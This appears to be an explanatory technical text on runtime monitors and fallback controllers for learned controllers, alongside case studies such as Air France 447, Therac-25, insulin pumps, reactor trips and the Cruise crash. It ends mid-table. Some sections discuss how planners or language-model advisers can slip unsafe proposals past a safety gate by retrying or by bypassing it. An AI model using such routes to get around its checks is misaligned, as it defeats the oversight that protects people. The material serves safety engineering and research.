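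*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built around a small neural network that balances an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor combines two angles and two speeds into one instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback controller should be able to recover.

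The monitor switches to the fallback controller when the index reaches 1 and switches back only when the index falls below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which can itself make a machine unstable. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, the fallback controller restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

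The monitor also switches to the fallback controller if the network's output is late. In 10,000 measured cycles, the slowest took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so a larger network might often have missed the deadline.

### The switching invariant

The monitor should allow an action only if the fallback controller can still keep the system safe starting from the resulting state.

Let R be a set of safe states such that, from any state in R, the fallback controller can keep the machine in R. If the machine is in state x and the proposed action a would take it to state f(x, a), the monitor allows a only if f(x, a) is in R. A machine that starts in R then stays there, because every approved action and every fallback action leads to a state in R. Being in R is therefore an invariant, meaning a property that remains true after every step. This holds no matter how good or bad the high-performance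 controller is.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its fallback controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so it needs

20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres.

If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 metres before the next check. The monitor must detect at least 39.3 metres of clear road before it lets the car hold its speed for another cycle. A monitor that checked only the present distance would approve one more cycle at 38 metres, leaving the car 36 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at 4 metres per second.

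The answer also depends on the proposed action. At 40 metres the car may hold its speed, because at the next check it will have 38 metres left and need 37.3 to stop. If the model proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car will have about 38 metres left but need 38.4, so the monitor must reject the proposal. Less frequent checks require more room. If the monitor checks every half-second, the car covers 10 metres between checks instead of 2.

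The pendulum's monitor checks the current state but does not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The omission caused no problems in their tests. They also simulated the edge of that region with the pendulum's physical properties varied by 5 per cent and found no state from which the fallback controller failed to recover. These results are good evidence that the design works for a pendulum, but they do not prove it.

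### Perception errors

The braking calculation depends on accurate distance estimates. If the perception software overestimates every distance by 20 per cent, the monitor starts braking at a reading of 39.3 metres, when the lorry is only 32.8 metres away. The car hits it at 7.4 metres per second (27 km/h). If the software misses the lorry, the monitor approves every action until the car hits it at full speed. The monitor applies its rule correctly in both cases. Zheng and colleagues give the similar example of a pedestrian missing from the system's description of the scene, which can make formally correct reasoning useless.

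An extra margin can cover an error of known size. For example, if readings are never more than 5 per cent too high, the monitor can require 41.3 metres. But a margin can't cover an object missing from the data, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs can at best give a warning. The monitor therefore needs its own information about obstacles, from a source engineers can verify.

In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a neural network to drive a small rover along a corridor. The rover had a camera and a lidar, but the monitor used only the lidar, which measures distance directly. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

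Bansal and colleagues tested perception monitors in a simulated car. To simulate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands the learned driving model had given on an empty road, and they ran each test configuration ten times. An earlier monitor, Perception Simplex, brings the car to a full stop for any critical obstacle the model has missed. The newer monitor also uses the model's estimate of lane positions, so it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

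| | Learned model alone | Earlier monitor | Monitor with lane estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

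Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor to use output from the model it guards. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can borrow one function from the model and keep the original guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that function works correctly and is independent of obstacle detection. If both functions fail, the newer monitor can be worse than the earlier one, because the car may coast when it should brake if a lorry is assigned to the wrong lane. In the tested car, one network produces both estimates from the same sensor data, and learned models often err together, so a joint failure seems more plausible than the proof's independence condition suggests. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

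### Black-box Simplex and safety filters

The classic Simplex design requires engineers to verify the fallback controller in advance. Black-box Simplex replaces this with checks during operation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extending the Simplex principle to controllers whose internal workings are unavailable.

In the car, each proposal would be a complete plan, such as "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop". The monitor simulates the whole plan and stores it if it is safe. If the next plan fails the check or arrives late, the car carries out the rest of the stored plan, which ends with the car at rest. This approach requires a trustworthy simulation that finishes within every cycle.

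Other designs correct an unsafe action instead of rejecting it. A safety filter replaces the model's proposed action with the closest permitted one. One common method uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region. For the car, this could be the distance to the lorry minus the distance needed to stop. The filter then limits how fast this margin may shrink, for example by at most a tenth per cycle.

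If the lorry comes into view at 57.3 metres, the margin is 20 metres and may shrink by up to 2 metres in the next cycle. Holding speed shrinks it by exactly 2 metres, so the filter changes nothing. If the lorry comes into view at 47.3 metres, the margin is 10 metres and may shrink by only 1 metre. The filter then changes "hold speed" to braking at about 2.8 metres per second squared, less than half of full braking. The rover's monitor is similar but simpler. It caps the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as a wall gets closer, and brings the rover to a full stop only in the innermost zone.

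A monitor can also report the broken limit to the planner and request another proposal. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car completed 29 of 39 routes, usually by changing lanes before it had to brake. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining these responses by correcting isolated unsafe actions and switching to the fallback controller when the system's assumptions no longer hold.

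### Safety claims that rest on the gate

Developers retrain models far more often than anyone can repeat a full safety assessment. If the safety claim depends only on the gate, meaning the monitor and its fallback controller, developers can replace the model without redoing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works under three conditions. Every action the gate would approve must be safe, the model must be able to control the brakes or valves only through the gate, and engineers must have certified the fallback controller. A bad model then triggers the fallback controller more often but does not raise the upper limit on the probability of an accident.

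The condition on the approved set is hard to meet when a planner can submit many proposals. Suppose a gate tests each proposal separately and approves 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If a planner submits ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 50 proposals it is about 92 per cent. This can happen without hostile intent, because many planners try again after a rejection.

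Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate identify every state consistent with the sensor data and approve only actions that are safe in all of them. If this calculation is exact, the planner can't get an unsafe action approved by retrying. The remaining statistical risk is that the true state lies outside the estimated range, and this risk needs a limit for the whole trip. At ten decisions a second, an error probability of one in a million per decision can add up to 3.6 per cent an hour.

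The gate runs into a harder limit when it cannot observe the whole state. Suppose a child may be standing behind a parked van, and the sensor data are the same whether or not the child is there. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the probability that the gate approves driving past at full speed when the child is there, β is the probability that it refuses when nobody is there, and δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ = 0, a gate that approves 99 per cent of the time when nobody is there will also approve at least 99 per cent of the time when the child is there. If a better sensor raises δ to 0.3, that gate will still approve at least 69 per cent of the time when the child is there.

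A more sophisticated monitor cannot get around this inequality, but the car can avoid the dilemma by slowing to a speed that is safe in both cases. Road designers can also put up a fence so that no child can be there. If neither option is available, the gate has to hand control to the fallback controller.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on changing the model that a runtime monitor checks. Simulated cars had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget while the researchers injected faulty commands. Over 108 runs per method, the success rate was 44 per cent both with no monitor and with a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety. A monitor that also predicted each command's effect on the mission raised it to 73 per cent. In a smaller test of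 36 runs per method, the new monitor achieved 75 per cent with both a rule-based planner and a learned one, which succeeded in only 28 per cent of runs on its own.

The fallback controller slowed the car and kept it in its lane, but nobody had proved that this was enough. In all 30 failures the researchers analysed, the fallback controller took over but did not prevent the mission from failing, and 24 of the failures involved a breach of the driving-safety limits. The monitor predicted where the planner's command would lead without checking whether the fallback controller could recover from there, so it did not enforce the switching invariant.

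### Therac-25 and independent protection

The Therac-25 was a 1980s radiotherapy machine that ran on conventional software. In X-ray mode, an intense electron beam struck a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. In electron mode, a much weaker beam went to the patient without passing through the target. Earlier models had separate circuits that prevented the intense beam from firing unless the target was in place. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left most of this protection to the software.

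If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the change. The machine then fired the intense beam with no target in the way. This and another software fault contributed to six known massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three patients died. In some cases, overloaded dose sensors reported too little radiation, and the operator pressed the key to continue.

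Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, found that the older Therac-20 had a related software fault. In that machine, the fault only blew fuses, because independent circuits stopped the beam. A protective channel should therefore not depend on the software it guards, or on sensors that fail in the same situations.

The same applies to a monitor that shares a computer with a neural network. Nesti and colleagues ran a rover's neural network and monitor in isolated partitions of one chip, and only the network's partition had an internet connection. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor kept slowing the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

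However, the isolation was incomplete. The researchers kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered the small zones sufficient partly because the network could not normally command speeds above 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit. The rover completed the test, but this part of its safety argument still depended on the network. Using a single chip also leaves both sides exposed to the same power failure.

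### The Auto GCAS record

The best operational record of a system like this comes from fighter aircraft, where the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses conventional software to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

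The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and regained it after the aircraft had begun to recover. Pilots can override the system.

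The system waits until the last moment to act so that it doesn't interrupt legitimate low flying. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists as a requirement that it activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force introduced the system.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, on a page that seems to date from about 2019. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same numbers as minimums when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on two types of aircraft.

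These saves are strong evidence that a simple fallback controller can rescue a capable but fallible one. They are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but did not. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a car's monitor because terrain doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is nearly always safe. But it relies on GPS and its terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. A wrong position could cause it to act wrongly, just as a wrong distance does with the car's monitor.

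### Language models in industrial plants

A language model that advises plant operators can diagnose a problem correctly and still recommend a dangerous response. Misra and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor that has lost cooling. The model may identify the fault but give advice that relies on a suspect flow reading, skips a required step or would take effect too late.

Their ADMITBench framework therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It converts each recommendation into a structured record and tests it against a description of the plant, its procedures and its hazards. These are the five checks, with an example of what each could catch:

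| Check | A proposal that would fail |
|---|---|
| Complete and valid record | It names a valve that does not exist |
| Valid evidence | It relies on an outdated temperature reading |
| Understanding of the hazard | It ignores the risk of overheating |
| Authority and procedure | It orders a valve to open when the model may only advise |
| Physical consequences | A simulation shows the pressure exceeding its limit |

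A proposal that fails any check is ineligible, however well it does on the others. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as proper answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. In one distillation-column case, the only acceptable response is to escalate. The plant description sets how far ahead the simulation must run, so a model cannot get an unsafe proposal accepted by choosing a period too short to show a delayed explosion.

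ADMITBench evaluates models before use and does not control a plant. Its first release covers two simplified processes and reports no results for any language model, so it shows what a pre-use check could test but not how well current models would perform.

The checks are only as reliable as the plant description, which people have to write. If the description omits a reaction between two chemicals, the gate may approve mixing them. A model that keeps submitting new proposals is more likely to find such an omission. The gate also cannot verify that a persuasive explanation is true. Misra and colleagues warn that a confident wrong answer can encourage operators to rely too heavily on the machine.

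Free text is also a problem when the model only advises, because an operator who can read the full answer before the gate has checked it could act on unchecked advice. This breaks Wan and colleagues' no-bypass condition. A plant could show operators only the recommendations that have passed, but they would then lose explanations that might help them notice a mistake in the plant description. A rule that skips the checks whenever the model reports high confidence would also bypass the gate.

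### The cost of needless interventions

The switching invariant does not require the car to make progress, so a car that stays parked satisfies it. The earlier perception monitor prevented every collision in Bansal and colleagues' tests, but it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle was in another lane. People may switch off a system that interrupts them too often, and lose its protection.

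More interventions do not necessarily bring more safety or success. In the experiments by Tsai and Hariri, one collision-avoidance method intervened about 50 times per run and completed 40 per cent of missions, compared with 44 per cent when the car had no monitor. Their own monitor intervened far less when it looked further ahead:

| Steps predicted | Missions completed despite faults | Interventions per run | Acceptable commands rejected in fault-free runs |
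|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

When the monitor predicted only a short time ahead, it detected problems late and had to intervene repeatedly. The share of acceptable commands it rejected rose and then fell, perhaps because there were few fault-free runs.

Better measurements also reduce needless interventions, because the gate can approve more actions when the sensors have ruled out more of the dangerous states. For example, a car doesn't have to stop for a lorry if its sensors show that the lorry is in the next lane.

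A stronger fallback controller lets the monitor intervene later. If the car could reliably brake at 8 metres per second squared, it would need 31 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, including the distance travelled during the monitoring cycle, instead of 39.3. But the monitor may use that deceleration only where the brakes can achieve it. On a wet road that allows 3 metres per second squared, the car needs nearly 73 metres, so a monitor set for 31 would intervene far too late.

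## Continuing with reduced functions

A car that has lost a sensor may still be able to finish the trip at a lower speed, or at least reach a car park. Graceful degradation means giving up functions or performance in planned steps like these. Designers set out the steps in a mode table, which lists what has failed, what the machine may still do, for how long, and what triggers a switch to another mode.

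### A car with a shorter view

Suppose an automated car normally detects obstacles 120 metres ahead, but its long-range sensor fails and the remaining sensors reach only 50 metres. The car has to be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a total delay of 0.3 seconds, its speed v must satisfy

0.3v + v² ÷ (2 × 6) ≤ 50.

This allows about 82 km/h, down from 130 km/h with the full view. On a wet road, where braking deceleration is only 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 59 km/h.

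A car doing 59 km/h on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The fault therefore reduces the car's operational design domain as well as its speed, and the domain no longer includes motorways, at least in the rain. It may also have to exclude some junctions. If the car needs five seconds to cross a road and can see only 50 metres to the side, it can cross safely only where traffic moves at less than 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Slowing the car down doesn't help here, because the danger comes from the speed of the other vehicles.

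A mode table for this car might look like this:

| Mode | Working sensors | What the car may do | Time limit | Trigger for the next step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | Use all approved roads, up to 130 km/h | None | Long-range sensor fails |
| Reduced | 50-metre view | Leave the motorway at the next exit and finish the trip at up to 80 km/h, or 55 km/h in the wet | 30 minutes | Another forward sensor fails, or time runs out |
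| Crawl | 15-metre view | Drive to the nearest parking place at up to 30 km/h | 2 minutes | Any further fault, or time runs out |
| Stop | Any | Stay parked | Until repaired | None |

The time limits reduce the chance of a second fault while the car has few backups left. If the next sensor fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during a 30-minute trip is 1 in 20,000. If the operator keeps the car in service for a week, at 20 hours a day, the chance is about 1.4 per cent.

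The table also needs a rule for returning to normal driving. A sensor with a loose connector may recover and fail again every few minutes, and a car that resumed normal driving after each recovery would keep speeding up and slowing down. A cautious rule lets the car resume only after it has parked and the sensor has passed a self-test.

The transition rules are a function that takes the current mode and an event and returns the next mode. In *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*, Beneyto, Puig and colleagues (2021) built such a model for people who use automated insulin delivery. It has three normal modes (such as resting or digesting a meal), three fault modes and 20 transitions. When a patient announces a meal, the software switches to the meal mode at once. If the glucose readings still don't fit that mode after 15 minutes, it switches to a fault mode for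 misreported meals.

If the evidence matches none of the listed transitions, the software stays in its current mode. That seems a reasonable default for following a patient's day, though the researchers tested the system only in simulation. It would be a poor default for the car, which should respond to an unforeseen combination of faults by switching to the most restrictive mode it can still carry out.

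### Insulin delivery without glucose readings

An insulin pump has no state it can safely stay in after a fault, because too much insulin can push glucose low enough to make a person lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, explain that low glucose is the greater danger in the short term. A pump can withhold the next dose but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and even rapid-acting insulin has its peak effect about 75 minutes after delivery.

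Stopping the pump is a good response to low glucose, but only for a while. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, and the pump supplies only the rapid-acting kind, whose effect lasts up to eight hours. An interruption that left someone without insulin all night would therefore be dangerous. Blauw and colleagues recommend that patients be able to safely interrupt automated control for at least 15 minutes, for example to replace a sensor.

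When the glucose signal disappears, the pump could also keep delivering insulin at the last rate the algorithm chose. Suppose a patient normally needs 1 unit an hour, and the algorithm had temporarily raised this to 3 units before the signal failed. Over an eight-hour night, the patient would receive 16 units too many, roughly the dose Bequette and colleagues cite for a large meal. If the pump returned to the normal rate after 30 minutes, the excess would be only 1 unit.

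*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial planned for 84 people. A phone ran the algorithm and sent the insulin pump a new rate every ten minutes, up to a fixed maximum. If glucose readings became unavailable, the pump would return to the patient's normal preprogrammed delivery within 30 minutes.

| Working parts | Insulin delivery | Automatic protection against low glucose |
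|---|---|---|
| Sensor, phone and pump | Rate recalculated every 10 minutes | Insulin stops at or below 4.3 mmol/L (77 mg/dL), or when glucose is falling rapidly |
| Sensor and pump | Preprogrammed rate | Pump stops insulin at its own low-glucose setting |
| Pump and phone, no glucose readings | Preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes | None |

The arrangement in the middle row improved on earlier systems, which left the patient with only the preprogrammed rate when the link to the phone broke. In the trial, the pump received the sensor's readings directly and could suspend delivery without the phone.

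In the bottom row, the pump cannot respond to low glucose because it has no reading. Suppose the system has just stopped insulin at 70 mg/dL when the sensor fails. The preprogrammed delivery then starts within half an hour, whether or not the patient's glucose has recovered. The patient needs an alarm and a finger-prick test before that happens.

The Omnipod 5, a commercial system, handles the loss similarly. According to Omnipod's guide for caregivers, it normally adjusts insulin every five minutes based on its prediction of glucose an hour ahead, and always pauses insulin when glucose is below 60 mg/dL. After 20 minutes without readings, its app displays "Limited". Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology* describes this mode as basal-only, meaning that the pump delivers only the background insulin a person needs between meals. The algorithm runs on the pump, so a flat phone battery should not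 trigger this mode.

For faults in the pump's own processor, Blauw and colleagues propose a second processor that checks the main one and, if it finds a fault, stops the pump immediately and warns the patient. A preprogrammed rate is a sensible fallback only if the pump can be relied on to deliver it. If the pump might deliver any amount, a short period without insulin is the smaller risk.

### Air France 447

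The flight controls of the Airbus A330 also have a set of reduced modes, in conventional software. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, describes these modes, called control laws. They determine how the computers translate a pilot's movements of the sidestick. The main ones are:

| Control law | Raising or lowering the nose | Rolling left or right | Protection against a stall |
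|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stick sets how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down | Stick sets the rate of roll | Computers prevent it |
| Alternate 2 | As in normal law | Stick moves the control surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Stick moves the control surfaces directly | Stick moves the control surfaces directly | Warning only |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The computers need a reliable airspeed to offer full protection, so they compare three measurements and normally use the middle one. If one measurement differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch to alternate 2 if the value in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second.

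On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The voting failed because the fault affected several channels at once. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a form of alternate 2.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The original fault, an incorrect airspeed reading, lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

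The aircraft was still flyable in the reduced mode. It would have almost held its altitude without nose-up or nose-down input, and it needed only moderate corrections in roll. Crews in earlier incidents of this kind had avoided large deviations from their flight paths. But neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

The way the mode changed made the crew's task harder. The cockpit messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, but none indicated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. One message read "PROT LOST", although some protections remained. BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying did not fully register the change of law and still believed that the aircraft could not stall.

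Some functions also came back automatically. The autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button, but the flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. Once, it reappeared with its target changed to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks this probably played a role, because the pilot may have concluded from the bars that raising the nose was correct.

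The stall warning was misleading in another way. To prevent false alarms, it was designed to stop when all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. During the stall, lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could make the measurements valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot made the mistake of raising the nose in response, and the warning stopped.

Holding the last command was also a poor default for the engines, as it would be for insulin delivery. When the automatic thrust disconnected, the engines stayed at 84 per cent on the fan-speed scale because the system had just been slowing the aircraft slightly. Level flight required 95 per cent. A pilot moved the thrust levers 13 seconds later, so the low setting made only a small contribution.

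French courts have disagreed about how much Airbus and Air France were to blame. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court blamed them for not dealing sooner with the known icing problem and with inadequate pilot training.

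The crew had to cope with several changes at once, without warning, and work out the cause themselves. An autopilot cannot safely keep using a false airspeed, but it might hold a suitable nose angle and thrust for a few seconds while the display shows the pilots the fault and the values to maintain. The crew's written procedure also relied on nose angle and thrust, but they had to recognise the fault before they could find the procedure.

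### Weak points of reduced modes

Problems with a rarely used mode can go unnoticed. The two co-pilots' lack of training is one example, and skills also fade without practice. A stored insulin rate can also go out of date. Suppose a patient's background need falls from 1 unit an hour to 0.7 over several months. The algorithm adapts, so daily control stays good and nobody thinks to change the stored rate. When the sensor fails one night, the pump returns to that rate and delivers 2.4 units too many over eight hours. Software could catch this by regularly comparing the stored rate with what the algorithm has recently delivered. A robotaxi operator could likewise test the reduced mode by scheduling some trips in it while all the sensors are working.

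Returning to full automation too soon can be as harmful as staying in a reduced mode too long. Bequette and colleagues describe what happens when a sleeping patient rolls off a glucose sensor. Pressure had lowered the sensor's reading, which now climbs steeply back to the true value, and an algorithm may mistake the climb for a meal and deliver too much insulin. One detection method missed 12 per cent of these pressure events in 1,125 nights of home use, so a pump could also wait for several consistent readings before it resumes full automation. With a reading every five minutes, waiting for three would keep the pump in the reduced mode for at least ten extra minutes, which is reasonable if it prevents repeated switching.

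Users also have to know which mode they are in. Blauw and colleagues insist that patients must be able to tell very clearly whether automated control is working and, if they take over, see how much insulin they have already received. A sleeping patient is unlikely to see a message on a phone screen. In the trial system, the phone signalled when automated control stopped, but a phone can't do this if its battery is flat. At least one alarm should therefore come from a part that is still working, such as the pump.

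A mode meant for minutes can also last much longer than its designers expected. A sensor's radio signal travels poorly through the body, so a patient who sleeps in the wrong position may block it for hours. Blauw and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a replacement sensor took hours to become reasonably accurate, sometimes more than 12 in their experience. According to Abbott's *References & Disclaimers*, the Omnipod 5 stays in its limited mode while a new sensor warms up. It then returns to full automation. A second sensor would supply readings during these gaps.

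A time limit helps only if the machine can enter a safer state when the limit expires. The car can park, but the pump cannot simply stop, so its alarm has to grow more insistent until someone checks the patient's glucose with a meter and restores the signal.

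## Stopping safely

A machine can hurt people while it is shutting down, before it reaches a safe state. Engineers therefore treat the shutdown as a task of its own. They define the safe state, check that the machine can reach it from every operating state, and provide the energy and control to get there. They also make sure the machine can stay there, and they decide which checks it must pass before it restarts.

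Suppose an automated car loses its main power supply on a motorway, and its safe state is to be parked on the hard shoulder. The check of operating states would find tunnels that have no hard shoulder and level crossings where the car must not stop. The car also needs steering, brakes and some sensors until it is at rest. If these draw 2 kilowatts for 30 seconds, they use about 17 watt-hours, roughly what a phone battery holds, but this energy has to come from a battery that the first fault cannot drain.

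### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three ways to stop a machine. *Stop Categories*, from the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises them, and wenglor's *Stop Category* also covers which ones a machine may use in an emergency.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
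| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On | No |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, but without power the motors can't brake the machine. A heavy saw blade that its motor could stop in seconds may coast for a minute. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake, so it needs a working controller. A timer can cut the power if the controller takes too long. According to Schneider Electric, designers choose the category from a risk assessment of the machine. If a learned model normally controls the motors, the controlled stop should not depend on it, because the model may be the reason for stopping.

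### Loss of power as the trip signal

Nuclear engineers design reactors to shut down when they lose power, just as a traditional railway signal shows stop when it loses power. The reactors' protection systems use conventional equipment and no AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a design in which power flows through two circuit breakers to the machinery that holds up the control rods. If either breaker opens, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker stays closed only while current flows through its coil, so a broken wire in the coil's circuit also shuts down the reactor.

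Sensors can follow the same rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that a failed sensor acts as if it had detected a dangerous condition. This alone would cause many needless shutdowns. One remedy is to arrange four sensors in two pairs. Either sensor can trip its pair's channel, but the reactor shuts down only when both channels trip.

If each sensor independently has a 1 per cent chance of tripping falsely, each channel has about a 2 per cent chance, and the chance of a needless shutdown is about 0.04 per cent. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger, the reactor fails to trip about 0.02 per cent of the time, because both sensors in the same channel have to miss it. The arrangement therefore makes both errors less likely than a single sensor would, as long as the sensors fail independently.

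The principle does not protect against a mechanism that sticks. On 22 February 1983, both breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open when the protection system sent a trip signal, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The same thing happened three days later. *Issue 75*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributes the failures to improper maintenance, which caused excessive wear in the relays that receive the signal. Checking whether the automatic trip had worked after the first shutdown would have revealed the fault before the second. The Westinghouse design also has a second coil that opens the breaker when current flows through it, so the trip no longer depends on one mechanism.

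Gravity cannot insert the control rods in General Electric's boiling-water reactors, because the rods enter the core from below. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric (GE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, a trip releases air from a set of valves, which then open and let stored water pressure push the rods up. A loss of air pressure can therefore start a shutdown, but completing it requires a charged water tank.

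A watchdog timer applies the same principle to a learned controller if it stops the machine whenever the controller stops sending signals. This works well for a conveyor belt but poorly for a car in the fast lane.

### Where a car should stop

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that safety is outside the standard's stated scope. The designer still has to decide whether the car should stop in the lane, pull over or drive on to an exit.

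Suppose a car on a motorway loses some of its sensor data, and a recovery crew needs 30 minutes to reach it. The table gives the expected number of serious crashes per 10,000 such events. All the figures are illustrative.

| Choice | While moving | While standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 5 | 300 | 305 |
| Pull over to the hard shoulder | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Drive to the next exit and park | 12 | 0 | 12 |

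Driving on is slightly better than pulling over here, but a worse fault changes the order. If the car can see so little that changing lanes or driving on is ten times as dangerous, pulling over leads to 106 crashes and driving on to 120. If it is 50 times as dangerous, pulling over leads to 506 crashes and driving on to 600, and the car should brake in its lane.

The location matters just as much. On a quiet street where standing in the lane is 100 times safer than on the motorway, stopping in the lane leads to only 8 crashes. The figures also assume that one car stops at a time, unlike in the Wuhan outage. A car that always makes the same kind of stop will therefore sometimes make the wrong one. To choose well, it has to judge its own condition and its surroundings, possibly using the equipment that has just failed.

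### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan was in the lane to its left. The light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal.

The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The car's software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in its lane. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Koopman reconstructed the next 12 seconds from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

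| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
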